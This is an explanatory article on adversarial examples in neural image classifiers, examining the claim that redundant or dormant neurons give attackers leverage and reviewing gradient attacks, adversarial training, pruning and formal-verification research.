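# Redundant neurons as an explanation of adversarial examples

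## Adversarial examples and the claim about redundant neurons

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer. The usual illustration, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda that a neural network labels correctly. Someone then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network labels the result as something else. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and researchers have disagreed about the cause ever since. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis still saw "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism".

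One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is that trained networks contain neurons the task does not need. On this view, the spare neurons add decision logic (combinations of neuron activity that lead to one answer or another) that an attacker can trigger.

### Neurons, layers and classifiers

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For images, the input x is a long list of numbers (one per pixel, or three per pixel in colour) and the label might be "panda" or "ostrich". A neural network computes this function in stages called layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes on the total if it is positive. If the total is negative, it passes on zero. In one line:

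h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The "max(0, …)" is the ReLU function, short for rectified linear unit. Other nonlinear functions can take its place, but without one, the stacked layers would only compute another weighted sum. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower the loss L, which measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels.

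The formula implies that if a neuron's total is negative for a given input, the neuron contributes nothing to the network's answer, however large its outgoing weights are. It also implies that the network behaves like a single weighted sum of its inputs as long as the same neurons stay above zero.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f for the classifier, y for the correct label and d for the change. Then x' is an adversarial example if

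x' = x + d, with the size of d at most e, and f(x') ≠ y.

The definition needs the size limit e because, without it, replacing the panda with a picture of an ostrich would count as an attack. Researchers mostly measure size in one of two ways. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so it lets an attacker change every pixel a little. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and it also lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common limit on the maximum norm is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 255. Researchers have not settled on either norm as a measure of what people notice, and Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, call the choice an open question.

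An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that papers proposing attacks tend to report targeted results and papers proposing defences tend to report untargeted ones, because these are the harder tests of what each proposes.

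In the original, targeted attack, Szegedy and colleagues chose a label and searched for the smallest change to an image that made the network give that label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label various photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The search worked on every network they studied, including plain linear classifiers. Random noise is much less effective. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still got 51% of the digits right after noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable, while deliberate changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero.

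More strangely, adversarial examples built for one network also caused errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same shape on separate halves of the MNIST training images. They built adversarial examples for the first network, scaled the changes up to a size of 0.1, and tested the second network on them. It misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. This is hard to account for with an explanation that treats each network separately.

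### How attackers find the change

The 2013 search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. Training already computes a gradient, the list of slopes that tells how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. The same calculation gives the slope for each pixel, written ∇L(x, y). The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

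x' = x + e · sign(∇L(x, y))

On MNIST with e = 0.25, one such step made a maxout network (a relative of the ReLU network) misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent repeats the step. It moves a smaller distance a, recomputes the gradient at the new point and moves again:

next x = clip(current x + a · sign(∇L(current x, y)))

Here "clip" moves any pixel that is more than e from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the reference attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For each of several images, they started the attack from 100,000 random points within the limit, and the final losses were close together with no outliers. From these experiments, they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

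### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues also offered an explanation, now usually called the linearity hypothesis. Take the simplest possible classifier, which computes one score, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. An attacker who may change each input by e will raise the inputs with positive weights and lower the ones with negative weights. Every change then pushes the same way, and the score shifts by

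e · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and e is 0.01, one per cent of the brightness range. Each pixel moves the score by only 0.0001, but together they move it by 1, enough to turn a score of −0.5 into +0.5. If the same small changes go up or down at random, most of them cancel and the typical shift is about 0.01, a hundred times less. With a million inputs, assuming the weights don't shrink as inputs are added, the deliberate shift is 100 and the random one about 0.1. So the attacker's advantage over noise grows with the number of inputs, and no single pixel has to change visibly. *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026) makes a related argument, deriving that a network's resistance can be as little as 1/√d of the best possible, where d is the number of inputs.

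Goodfellow and colleagues tested the simple case with logistic regression, which is a single weighted sum with no neurons between input and output. A model trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of attacked ones, with e at 0.25. They then argued that deep networks inherit the problem because designers choose functions like ReLU for being nearly linear, which makes the networks easy to train. The success of a one-step attack that treats the network as linear is evidence for this, and so is the finding that a maxout network's scores changed in long straight segments along the attack direction.

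None of this requires redundant neurons, and Goodfellow and colleagues used transfer to argue against explanations that rely on excess capacity. If the errors came from capacity that the training data did not constrain, separately trained networks should use that capacity differently. Yet when a deep maxout network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. This is unsurprising on the linear view, because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights. Anyone who attributes the errors to redundant neurons has to explain why those neurons would lead two different networks to the same wrong label. The networks might learn the same incidental patterns from the data, but that is an extra assumption that needs its own evidence.

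*Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists the linearity hypothesis among the causes of vulnerability. The hypothesis accounts for the size of the combined effect of many small input changes, but it explains little about what happens inside a deep network when it produces the wrong label. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that no existing explanation gives a mechanism, in terms of what the network represents, for why particular changes succeed. An account in terms of neurons would try to fill that gap.

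### The redundancy claim in four steps

No single founding paper seems to set out the whole claim about neurons, so the version here is a reconstruction from several works. The nearest to a founding statement, by Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018), in *One Bit Matters*, concerns redundant features and inputs. *DeepCloak* (2017) proposes deleting unnecessary features from a trained network, and the survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) treats the removal of unnecessary neurons or features as a recognised route to resistance. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) mentions that removing redundant neurons sometimes helps, though its own concern is with highly influential ones. There is a version about connections too, in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022), which links attacks to what it calls "under-optimized edges". Put together, the claim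 has four steps:

1. *Surplus.* Trained networks contain redundant neurons, which one could remove, or rebuild from other neurons, without changing the outputs on ordinary data.
2. *Influence.* These neurons can still change the output when they take values that ordinary data does not produce.
3. *Reach.* Small changes to the input, within the size limit, can drive them to such values.
4. *Use.* Real attacks work mainly through these neurons, and not through the ones the task needs.

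ReLU makes the first two steps compatible, although they look contradictory. For example, a neuron might read the pixels directly and have a total that never rises above −0.5 on any ordinary image. ReLU makes its output zero on all of those images, so deleting it changes nothing on them. If the neuron feeds the "ostrich" score with a weight of 20, an attacker who raises the total from −0.5 to 0.1 adds 2 to that score. By the arithmetic of the previous section, with e at 0.01, this is within the attacker's reach only if the absolute values of the neuron's incoming weights sum to at least 60. This invented example shows only that the steps are compatible, and how often trained networks contain such neurons has to be measured.

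The hardest step is showing that attacks use the redundant neurons. A gradient attack changes the input in whatever way raises the loss, so redundant neurons may well activate during an attack that would have succeeded without them. Observation alone can't distinguish such an attack from one that depends on them, so the natural test is to remove the redundant neurons. If the claim is right, removal should make attacks harder and barely change ordinary accuracy. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because removal may also make the scores less sensitive to the pixels overall, and the linearity hypothesis would then predict harder attacks too.

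Two of the early findings limit the claim even before any such experiment. First, logistic regression has no intermediate neurons, yet adversarial examples still raised its error to 99%, so surplus neurons can't be necessary for adversarial examples. At most, they make deep networks easier to fool. Second, Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons and those that most strongly activated random combinations of neurons, and found the two kinds of collection equally meaningful. If a network stores its information in combinations of neurons, sorting individual neurons into needed and unneeded may be the wrong way to analyze it.

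### How to tell whether a network resists attack

Whether the prediction holds depends on what "harder to attack" means. The usual measure is adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the network still classifies correctly, and it depends on both the attack and the network.

The best-known way to raise it is adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked digits equal weight during training and cut the error on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the idea as a contest between two optimisations:

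choose the weights that minimise the average of [the largest L(x + d, y) over all allowed d]

Projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximization, and ordinary training handles the outer minimization. The resulting CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% of images altered by the one-step attack, and 45.8% of those altered by twenty steps of projected gradient descent. Testing with only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's resistance by about ten percentage points.

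Much larger errors are possible, because a defence can disrupt the attacker's search without removing the adversarial examples. The remedy is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

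Stochastic activation pruning, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, sets some neurons in each layer to zero at random, with odds that depend on how active they are. Its inventors had tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step and reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Another defence, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of on-off digits, which was meant to break the network's linearity. Its accuracy had been 50% against its inventors' own attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of the digits.

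Two years later most researchers proposing defences were testing them with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still got around all thirteen published defences they examined. One defence kept only the most active tenth of the neurons in each layer and silenced the rest, which seems close to the approach implied by the redundancy claim. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported adversarial accuracy of 50.0%. The constant switching of neurons had made the loss so jagged that the gradient at any one point was useless. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using gradients averaged over 20,000 random nearby points, accuracy dropped to 0.16%, worse than adversarial training achieves without the defence.

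The same mistake can occur with pruning, which removes weights or neurons from a network. If someone tests a pruned network on adversarial images made for the unpruned original, it may score well only because those images transfer badly. The attacker has to create new images using the pruned network's own weights and gradients. Even if that attack fails, the network may not be resistant, because the attack may have been poor, whereas one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of resistance.

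## What makes a neuron redundant

Removing the redundant neurons and attacking what is left requires first deciding which neurons are redundant. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) still treats this as a fundamental question. It defines a neuron as redundant if the neuron plays little part in how its layer reshapes the relations among neurons. Most other work uses one of five simpler meanings. A redundant neuron may be an exact copy of another neuron, a weighted sum of several others, a neuron whose removal barely changes the output, a neuron that stays near zero, or a neuron that someone has proved removable for every input in some region. These meanings overlap, but they differ in the set of inputs on which the neuron makes no difference, and that difference matters most for adversarial examples.

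### Copies and weighted sums

If a neuron h feeds a score with weight 2, it can be replaced with two copies that have the same incoming weights and each feed the score with weight 1. Together the copies contribute 1·h + 1·h = 2h, the same as the original neuron, for every input, including noise and adversarial examples. The new network has one redundant neuron but computes the same function, so any attack on one network works on the other, and a gradient attack takes the same steps on both.

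*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that copies of a neuron can have any outgoing weights that add up to the original weight. The weights can also add up to zero. For example, two copies with outgoing weights 5 and −5 cancel at every input, so adding or removing the pair leaves the function unchanged.

A neuron can be redundant in this sense even if deleting it without adjusting other weights would harm the network. If two copies of a neuron with output h each have weight 1, deleting one reduces their contribution from 2h to h, and doubling the other's weight restores it. The same applies to a neuron that is a weighted sum of others. If a neuron always equals h₁ + 2h₂ and feeds the score with weight 4, one can delete it after adding 4 to the outgoing weight of h₁ and 8 to that of h₂.

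Methods for shrinking networks often require only that neurons match closely on a sample of inputs. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges two neurons if their outputs over a batch of inputs are similar enough and they are on or off together for nearly all of the batch. The two neurons might still behave differently on an input unlike those in the batch.

### How the surplus grows with width

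In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) studied why very wide networks don't do worse on new data than narrow ones. They counted two kinds of surplus neuron. They call a neuron prunable if deleting it barely changes the function the network computes. They use "redundant" only for neurons whose values are weighted sums of the values of other neurons in the layer.

The researchers counted prunable neurons by estimating how many randomly chosen neurons they could delete before a fifth of the test images got a different label. They did this three times and kept the highest count. To count redundant neurons, they recorded the neurons' values on test images and applied principal component analysis, which finds how few combined quantities account for a given share of the variation. If 40 such quantities accounted for 95% of the variation in a layer of 100 neurons, they counted 60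 neurons as redundant.

Casper and colleagues varied the width of their networks from a quarter of the standard size to four times that size. The networks included ResNet18 and Inception-v3 (over a smaller range) on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10. They also trained small networks with a single hidden layer on synthetic data. The table gives the lowest and highest gain they report for each group. The gain is the average factor by which a count grows when the width doubles, so a gain of 2 means that the count grows in proportion to the width.

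| Networks | Gain in prunable neurons | Gain in redundant neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 and Inception-v3, ImageNet | 3.15–3.86 | 1.79–2.20 |
| AlexNet and ResNet56, CIFAR-10, true or random labels | 1.97–2.69 | 2.21–2.59 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, various regularisers | 2.70–2.93 | 2.17–2.39 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, various starting weights | 2.29–2.81 | 2.25–2.42 |
| One-hidden-layer networks, synthetic data | 2.03–2.14 | 2.08–2.45 |

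On ImageNet, the number of prunable neurons more than tripled each time the network's width doubled. At a gain of 3.15 per doubling, going from quarter to quadruple width would multiply them by about 98, while the network became only sixteen times as wide. Casper and colleagues calculated that the gains for prunable and redundant neurons should both average 2 in an untrained network with random weights, so the excess has to come from training. In AlexNet, low-variance starting weights led to more prunable neurons and high-variance ones to more redundant neurons.

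This is good evidence for the surplus step of the claim, but only in a loose sense, because deleting the supposedly surplus neurons changes a fifth of the labels on ordinary data. The number of needed neurons also grew with width, though more slowly, so a wide network isn't simply a narrow one with surplus neurons added.

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, applied a stricter test to the last hidden layer. They kept a random subset of its neurons and set the rest to zero, without retraining. On CIFAR-10, about 100 of 512 neurons were enough to keep accuracy on the training images near 100%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, about 200 of 1,024 were enough. A weighted sum of the neurons in such a subset could reproduce each of the other neurons almost perfectly, and the small errors behaved like independent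 noise.

Even these near-copies were useful, because they acted like repeated noisy measurements of the same features, and averaging over more of them lowered the error on new images. So a neuron can be redundant for fitting the training data and still improve the network. Doimo and colleagues found such near-copies only in networks trained with weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights) until they made no training errors. Casper and colleagues found redundant neurons without any such regularisation, perhaps because their test for redundancy was looser.

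### Dormant neurons

A dormant neuron stays at or near zero on ordinary data. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a formula from Sokar and colleagues:

activity score of a neuron = (its average absolute output over the data) / (the mean of that average over all neurons in its layer)

A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. Because the score is an average, a neuron that occasionally fires strongly can still count as dormant. For example, if the layer's mean is 1, a neuron that reaches 10 on one input in 10,000 and is zero on the rest scores only 0.001.

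Counts of dead neurons in language models vary widely. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) classed a neuron as dead only if it had both low activity and a weak training signal. On one set of web text, they found 5,633 dead neurons among the 524,288 in Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion weights. These made up about 1% of the total and were mostly in the early layers. Almost all of them were also dead on other web text, code and mathematics, so they were not just specialised for a different kind of text. In the first layer of another model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons were dead. Dewulf and colleagues describe these counts as preliminary.

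*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a much higher figure for models trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes values towards zero. More than 30% of their neurons stayed inactive through a whole training step of about a million tokens (pieces of words). However, *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The suggested reason is that these models use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that doesn't output exactly zero for all negative inputs. Adversarial examples occur in many kinds of networks, so an explanation based on dormant neurons can't depend on there being many of them.

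### Neurons that are provably removable

A neuron that stays at zero on thousands of inputs may still fire on the next one. In *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019) checked for this with a verifier, a program that either proves that no input has a certain effect or finds one that does. They worked on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons. They ran 20,000 random inputs through each network, and 1,069 neurons stayed at zero throughout. The verifier proved that 535 of them, or 4% of all the hidden neurons, are zero for every input. It ran out of time on 519 and found inputs that activate the other 15. The redundancy claim requires neurons like those 15, but the experiment did not test whether a small change to an ordinary input could activate them.

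Such proofs apply to a stated set of inputs. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, call two networks equivalent on a domain if they give the same output for every input in it. Their domain for MNIST contains every image whose 784 pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it includes random noise and every valid adversarial image. They could remove about 20% of the neurons from MNIST classifiers trained with a moderate L1 penalty that did not hurt accuracy. The smaller network gives the same output for every possible image, so those neurons were redundant, and removing them can't have made the network any harder to attack.

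Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, extended the approach beyond neurons that are always zero. If a neuron's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with no bend at zero, the next layer can do the same calculation using the product of the two sets of weights, and the neuron can be removed. A ReLU neuron is therefore removable whenever a straight line can replace its ReLU function, and Lahav and Katz give four criteria for this.

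The simplest kind of redundancy is phase redundancy. A neuron whose total never rises above zero is always inactive, so one can replace it with the constant 0. A neuron whose total never falls below zero is always active and passes the total on unchanged, so it is linear. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) uses this linearity to fold such neurons into the next layer.

Forward redundancy covers neurons that do switch on and off, but whose switching cancels out in a later layer. Under relaxed redundancy, one replaces the ReLU with the best-fitting line and accepts a small error. If the neuron's total ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), the worst error of the best line is

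−l·u / (2(u − l)).

This is 0.25 for a total between −1 and 1, but only about 0.005 for a total between −0.01 and 1, where the neuron is almost always active. Result-preserving redundancy allows the scores to change as long as the winning label stays the same for every input. For example, a neuron might only add to the score of a label that would win without it.

Lahav and Katz found that only 4.2% of the ACAS Xu neurons were phase-redundant over the full range of inputs. Accepting an error of up to 0.01 per neuron let them remove 4.9%, but they could then guarantee only that the output error was below 525. They then divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, which gave 32,768 small regions, and simplified the network separately for each region. In a random sample of 50 regions, they removed an average of 82.5% of the neurons, 70.2% through phase redundancy and 12.3% through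 result-preserving redundancy. In some regions they could remove every neuron, which left a single weighted sum.

The share rose from about 4% to over 80% mainly because each proof had to cover fewer inputs. The same logic applies to the images an attacker can reach from one photograph, which also form a small region. If a neuron is provably zero throughout that region, no attack on that photograph can use it. The reach step therefore needs neurons that are zero on ordinary images but not throughout the region around them. Finding these neurons by proof would be difficult in practice. In *Network Simplification*, the slides for their paper, Lahav and Katz don't expect slicing to work well on image classifiers, which have far more inputs.

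*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "redundant" differently, for neurons that a proof of robustness can allow to be either on or off. Such neurons can't necessarily be deleted.

### Redundant only on ordinary data

An invented classifier with two inputs shows how a redundant neuron could help an attacker. The only ordinary inputs are (0, 0), which should get a negative score, and (1, 1), which should get a positive one. The classifier computes

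score = 2x₁ − 1 + 50 · max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The last term is a neuron with an outgoing weight of 50. Both ordinary inputs have x₁ = x₂, so the neuron outputs zero on both, and the scores are −1 and 1 with or without it. Any test on ordinary data would class it as redundant. If an attacker moves (0, 0) to (0.02, −0.02), the neuron's output rises to 0.04, which adds 2 to the score. The score goes from −1 to 1.04 and the answer flips. Without the neuron, the same change gives a score of −0.96.

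The smallest change that works raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount d. With the neuron, the score is −1 + 2d + 100d, which reaches zero when d is about 0.01. Without it, the score is −1 + 2d, and d has to be 0.5. Deleting a neuron that does nothing on ordinary data therefore makes the necessary change about fifty times larger. All four steps of the redundancy claim hold in this case. However, the neuron can only add to the score, so making (1, 1) negative takes a change of 0.5 in either network.

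Neurons that fire all the time can create the same weakness. Casper and colleagues describe a pair of copies with outgoing weights (w + b)/2 and (w − b)/2, where b is large. The weights add up to w, so the pair does the work of one neuron with weight w, yet deleting either copy upsets the score. If the copies are exact, an attacker gains nothing from them. But suppose that one reads x₁ and the other x₂, so that they agree only on ordinary inputs. With w = 2 and b = 50, the classifier becomes

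score = 26 · max(0, x₁) − 24 · max(0, x₂) − 1.

The ordinary scores are still −1 and 1. But lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by slightly more than 0.02 each now makes the score for (1, 1) negative, because the large weights magnify the small difference between the two neurons. If the pair is merged into one neuron that takes x₁ as input and has weight 2, the attack again requires a change of 0.5.

A neuron that is redundant over all inputs does not help an attacker, because removing it leaves every adversarial example intact. Only a neuron that is redundant on ordinary data but not on all inputs can help. Exact proofs over all inputs identify the harmless neurons. The counts of redundant neurons by Casper, Doimo and Dewulf and their colleagues rest on samples of ordinary data, so they do not separate harmless neurons from possibly dangerous ones.

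### Why training may leave such a neuron in place

No designer would give an unused neuron an outgoing weight of 50, but training may not correct it. Suppose the neuron has output h, outgoing weight v and incoming weights wᵢ, and write g for the slope of the loss with respect to the score. The slopes that training uses are

- for v: g · h
- for wᵢ: g · v · xᵢ if the neuron's total is positive, and 0 otherwise.

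If the neuron never fires on the training data, both slopes are zero for every example. The data then have no effect on its weights, which stay near their random starting values or near whatever they were when the neuron last fired.

In *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) proved that adding ReLU neurons whose pre-activations are negative on every training input doesn't change the training loss. These neurons output zero on the training inputs, so the loss stays the same whatever their outgoing weights are, and even if their incoming weights change slightly. Fukumizu and colleagues note that the neurons can be nonzero on other inputs. They argue that the loss's insensitivity to these weights gives ReLU networks a better guarantee on new data than networks with smooth activation functions. That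 guarantee covers new inputs from the same source as the training data, not inputs that an attacker picks.

The two-input example doesn't depend on the neuron's total being exactly zero on ordinary inputs, which may look contrived. Subtracting 0.01 inside the neuron makes the total negative on those inputs, and the smallest successful change only rises from about 0.01 to about 0.015. A more serious doubt is that real training data vary a lot, so a neuron that a tiny change can activate would probably fire on some training image, and training could then adjust it. This wouldn't happen if the neuron responded only to a combination of pixel changes that hardly ever occurs in the data. Images with thousands of pixels allow many such combinations, but that doesn't show that trained networks contain neurons that respond to them.

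Weight decay shrinks the weights of these neurons even when training on the data does not. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a weight that gets no other updates shrinks to about 0.7% of its value in 100,000 steps. The outgoing weight of 50 would fall to about 0.34. The incoming weights would shrink by the same factor, and the size of the smallest successful attack on (0, 0) would return to almost 0.5.

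The protection depends on when the neuron stops firing. Training usually lowers the step size η towards the end, which slows the decay. If the neuron stops firing 10,000 steps before the end, when η is 0.001, its outgoing weight only falls from 50 to about 49.75.

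## How an unneeded feature could give an attacker control

In the two-input example, the dangerous neuron computes x₁ − x₂, which doesn't affect the right answer. An unneeded feature is a quantity like this, which a network computes and uses although people would say the task doesn't depend on it. Another example is the brightness of the paper behind a handwritten digit. An unneeded feature differs from a redundant neuron, because a network may spread the feature over many neurons, and those neurons may be active on every ordinary image. Still, if unneeded features could be shown to make classifiers vulnerable, the redundancy claim would have theoretical support. Two papers try to prove something of this kind.

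### When people and classifiers disagree about closeness

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, replace the usual limit on pixel changes with a human judge's sense of which inputs look alike. They split the classifier f₁ into two steps. It extracts features g₁(x) from the input and then applies a simple rule, such as a weighted sum, to get a label. They describe the judge f₂ in the same way, with features g₂(x). Each set of features gives its own distance between two inputs:

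- d₁(x, x') = the distance between g₁(x) and g₁(x')
- d₂(x, x') = the distance between g₂(x) and g₂(x')

An adversarial example is then an input x' that the judge finds close to x and labels the same as x, but that the classifier labels differently. Wang, Gao and Qi call a classifier strong-robust if this almost never happens:

P( f₁(x) = f₁(x'), given that f₂(x) = f₂(x') and d₂(x, x') < δ₂ ) > 1 − η

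Here δ₂ is the distance below which two inputs look alike to the judge, and η is a small number.

Their main theorem covers classifiers whose label stays the same within some small distance of almost every input. Such a classifier, they argue, is strong-robust exactly when

d₂(x, x') < δ₂ implies d₁(x, x') < δ₁, for every pair of inputs.

In other words, any two inputs that look alike to the judge must also look alike to the classifier. The condition runs in one direction only. A classifier may ignore differences that the judge sees, and this costs it accuracy but not robustness. It follows, according to the paper, that a single feature too many is enough to ruin robustness, however accurate the classifier is:

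| Features the classifier uses | Strong-robust? | Can be accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| All of the judge's, plus others | No | Yes |
| Some of the judge's, plus others | No | No |
| Exactly the judge's | Yes | Yes |
| Only some of the judge's | Yes | No |

The paper illustrates the top row with two features, and it is easy to put numbers to the picture. Let s be the feature that the judge uses and z an extra one. Suppose that the only ordinary inputs have (s, z) = (−1, −1), which should get the answer "no", and (1, 1), which should get "yes". The classifier computes

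score = s + 3z

and answers "yes" if the score is positive. It gets both inputs right, with scores of −4 and 4. An attacker who starts from (−1, −1) can leave s alone and raise z to 0.34. The score becomes −1 + 1.02 = 0.02, and the answer flips. The judge looks only at s, so for the judge the distance between the two inputs is zero.

Shrinking the weight on z doesn't protect the classifier under this definition. With a weight of 0.1, the attacker has to raise z from −1 to just over 10, but the judge ignores z, so the larger change doesn't affect its decision either. Shrinking the weight does help under the usual definition. If z is a weighted sum of pixels and each pixel can change by at most 0.01, the absolute pixel weights have to add up to more than about 133 for the attack to work on the original classifier, and 1,100 with the smaller weight on z. So under a pixel limit, an unneeded feature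 helps the attacker only if it has enough influence on the score and small pixel changes can move it far enough. These are the influence and reach steps of the redundancy claim, applied to a feature instead of a neuron.

In some applications, people can identify the unneeded feature. Wang, Gao and Qi mention two detectors of malicious PDF files that an automated search evaded every time. One feature the detectors used was whether the file had a long comment section, which has nothing to do with whether the file is malicious. A spammer could similarly add words in a font too small for anyone to notice. Wang, Gao and Qi also suggest that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks that extract far more features than they need are likely to have some of the unneeded ones in common.

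### A gap in the proof

The theorem is too strong. The proof that a strong-robust classifier must satisfy the condition starts with two inputs that are close for the judge but far apart for the classifier. The next step is to infer that the classifier gives them different labels, which doesn't follow from the assumptions. They guarantee that nearby inputs get the same label, but distant inputs may get the same label too, as two very different photographs of dogs should.

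A classifier that always answers "yes" is a counterexample to the result about unneeded features. It can compute any number of extra features, but it has no adversarial examples because its answer never changes. Wang, Gao and Qi list this constant classifier as strong-robust. A less trivial counterexample is a classifier that computes z and then gives it a weight of zero. The result therefore needs the extra condition that the classifier's answer changes somewhere within the range in which the attacker can move the feature.

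A smaller problem is that the paper treats inputs near the classifier's decision boundary as having probability zero. That is usually true of the boundary itself but not of a band of fixed width around it, so even a classifier that uses exactly the judge's features can have some adversarial examples in that band.

The experiments in the paper don't test the theorem either. On CIFAR-10, a residual network kept 94.3% accuracy when the researchers shifted pixel values up or down at random by 10 steps, but its accuracy fell to 29.6% when the fast gradient sign method chose the directions. This confirms that the network isn't strong-robust, but doesn't show which features are responsible. DeepCloak tries to act on the idea more directly by deleting features.

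### One irrelevant bit

*One Bit Matters*, by Wang, Friedland and colleagues, begins with a much smaller network that correctly reports whether two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, are equal. The researchers connected a third input x₃, which has no bearing on the answer, through two new weights. They tried all nine ways of setting these weights to −1, 0 or 1, and counted how many of the eight combinations of x₁, x₂ and x₃ the network got wrong.

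| Non-zero weights on x₃ | Number of settings | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 4 in each |
| Two | 4 | 4 in one, 6 in the other three |

Only the network that ignores x₃ completely makes no mistakes.

A simple version of such a network has two hidden neurons. One fires if x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, meaning both inputs are on, and the other fires if x₁ + x₂ is below 0.5, meaning both are off. The network outputs "equal" if either neuron fires. Suppose the first neuron's sum also includes x₃, with a weight of 1. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the network is still correct when x₃ = 0, because the sum is 1 and neither neuron fires. When x₃ = 1, the sum is 2, so the first neuron fires and the network wrongly outputs "equal".

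The counts of 6 are puzzling because there should be at most four errors. When x₃ is 0, its weights contribute nothing, so the network should get all four of those combinations right. In the simple version just described, the nine settings give between 0 and 3 errors. The published counts may come from a different coding of the inputs, or they may be wrong. The conclusion still holds, because the simple version also avoids errors only when both weights are zero.

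This example shows that an irrelevant quantity can influence the answer, but not that a small change in it can, because flipping x₃ is the largest possible change to that input.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues generalise from it by describing a trained network as a machine for erasing irrelevant bits. The network learns to discard the irrelevant variation in its training data, and an attacker supplies variation that it hasn't learned to discard. A second network trained on similar data will have learned to discard roughly the same variation, which would explain why the same attack works on both.

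### Redundancy measured in bits

To make this precise, *One Bit Matters* uses entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the value of a random quantity. If the quantity takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

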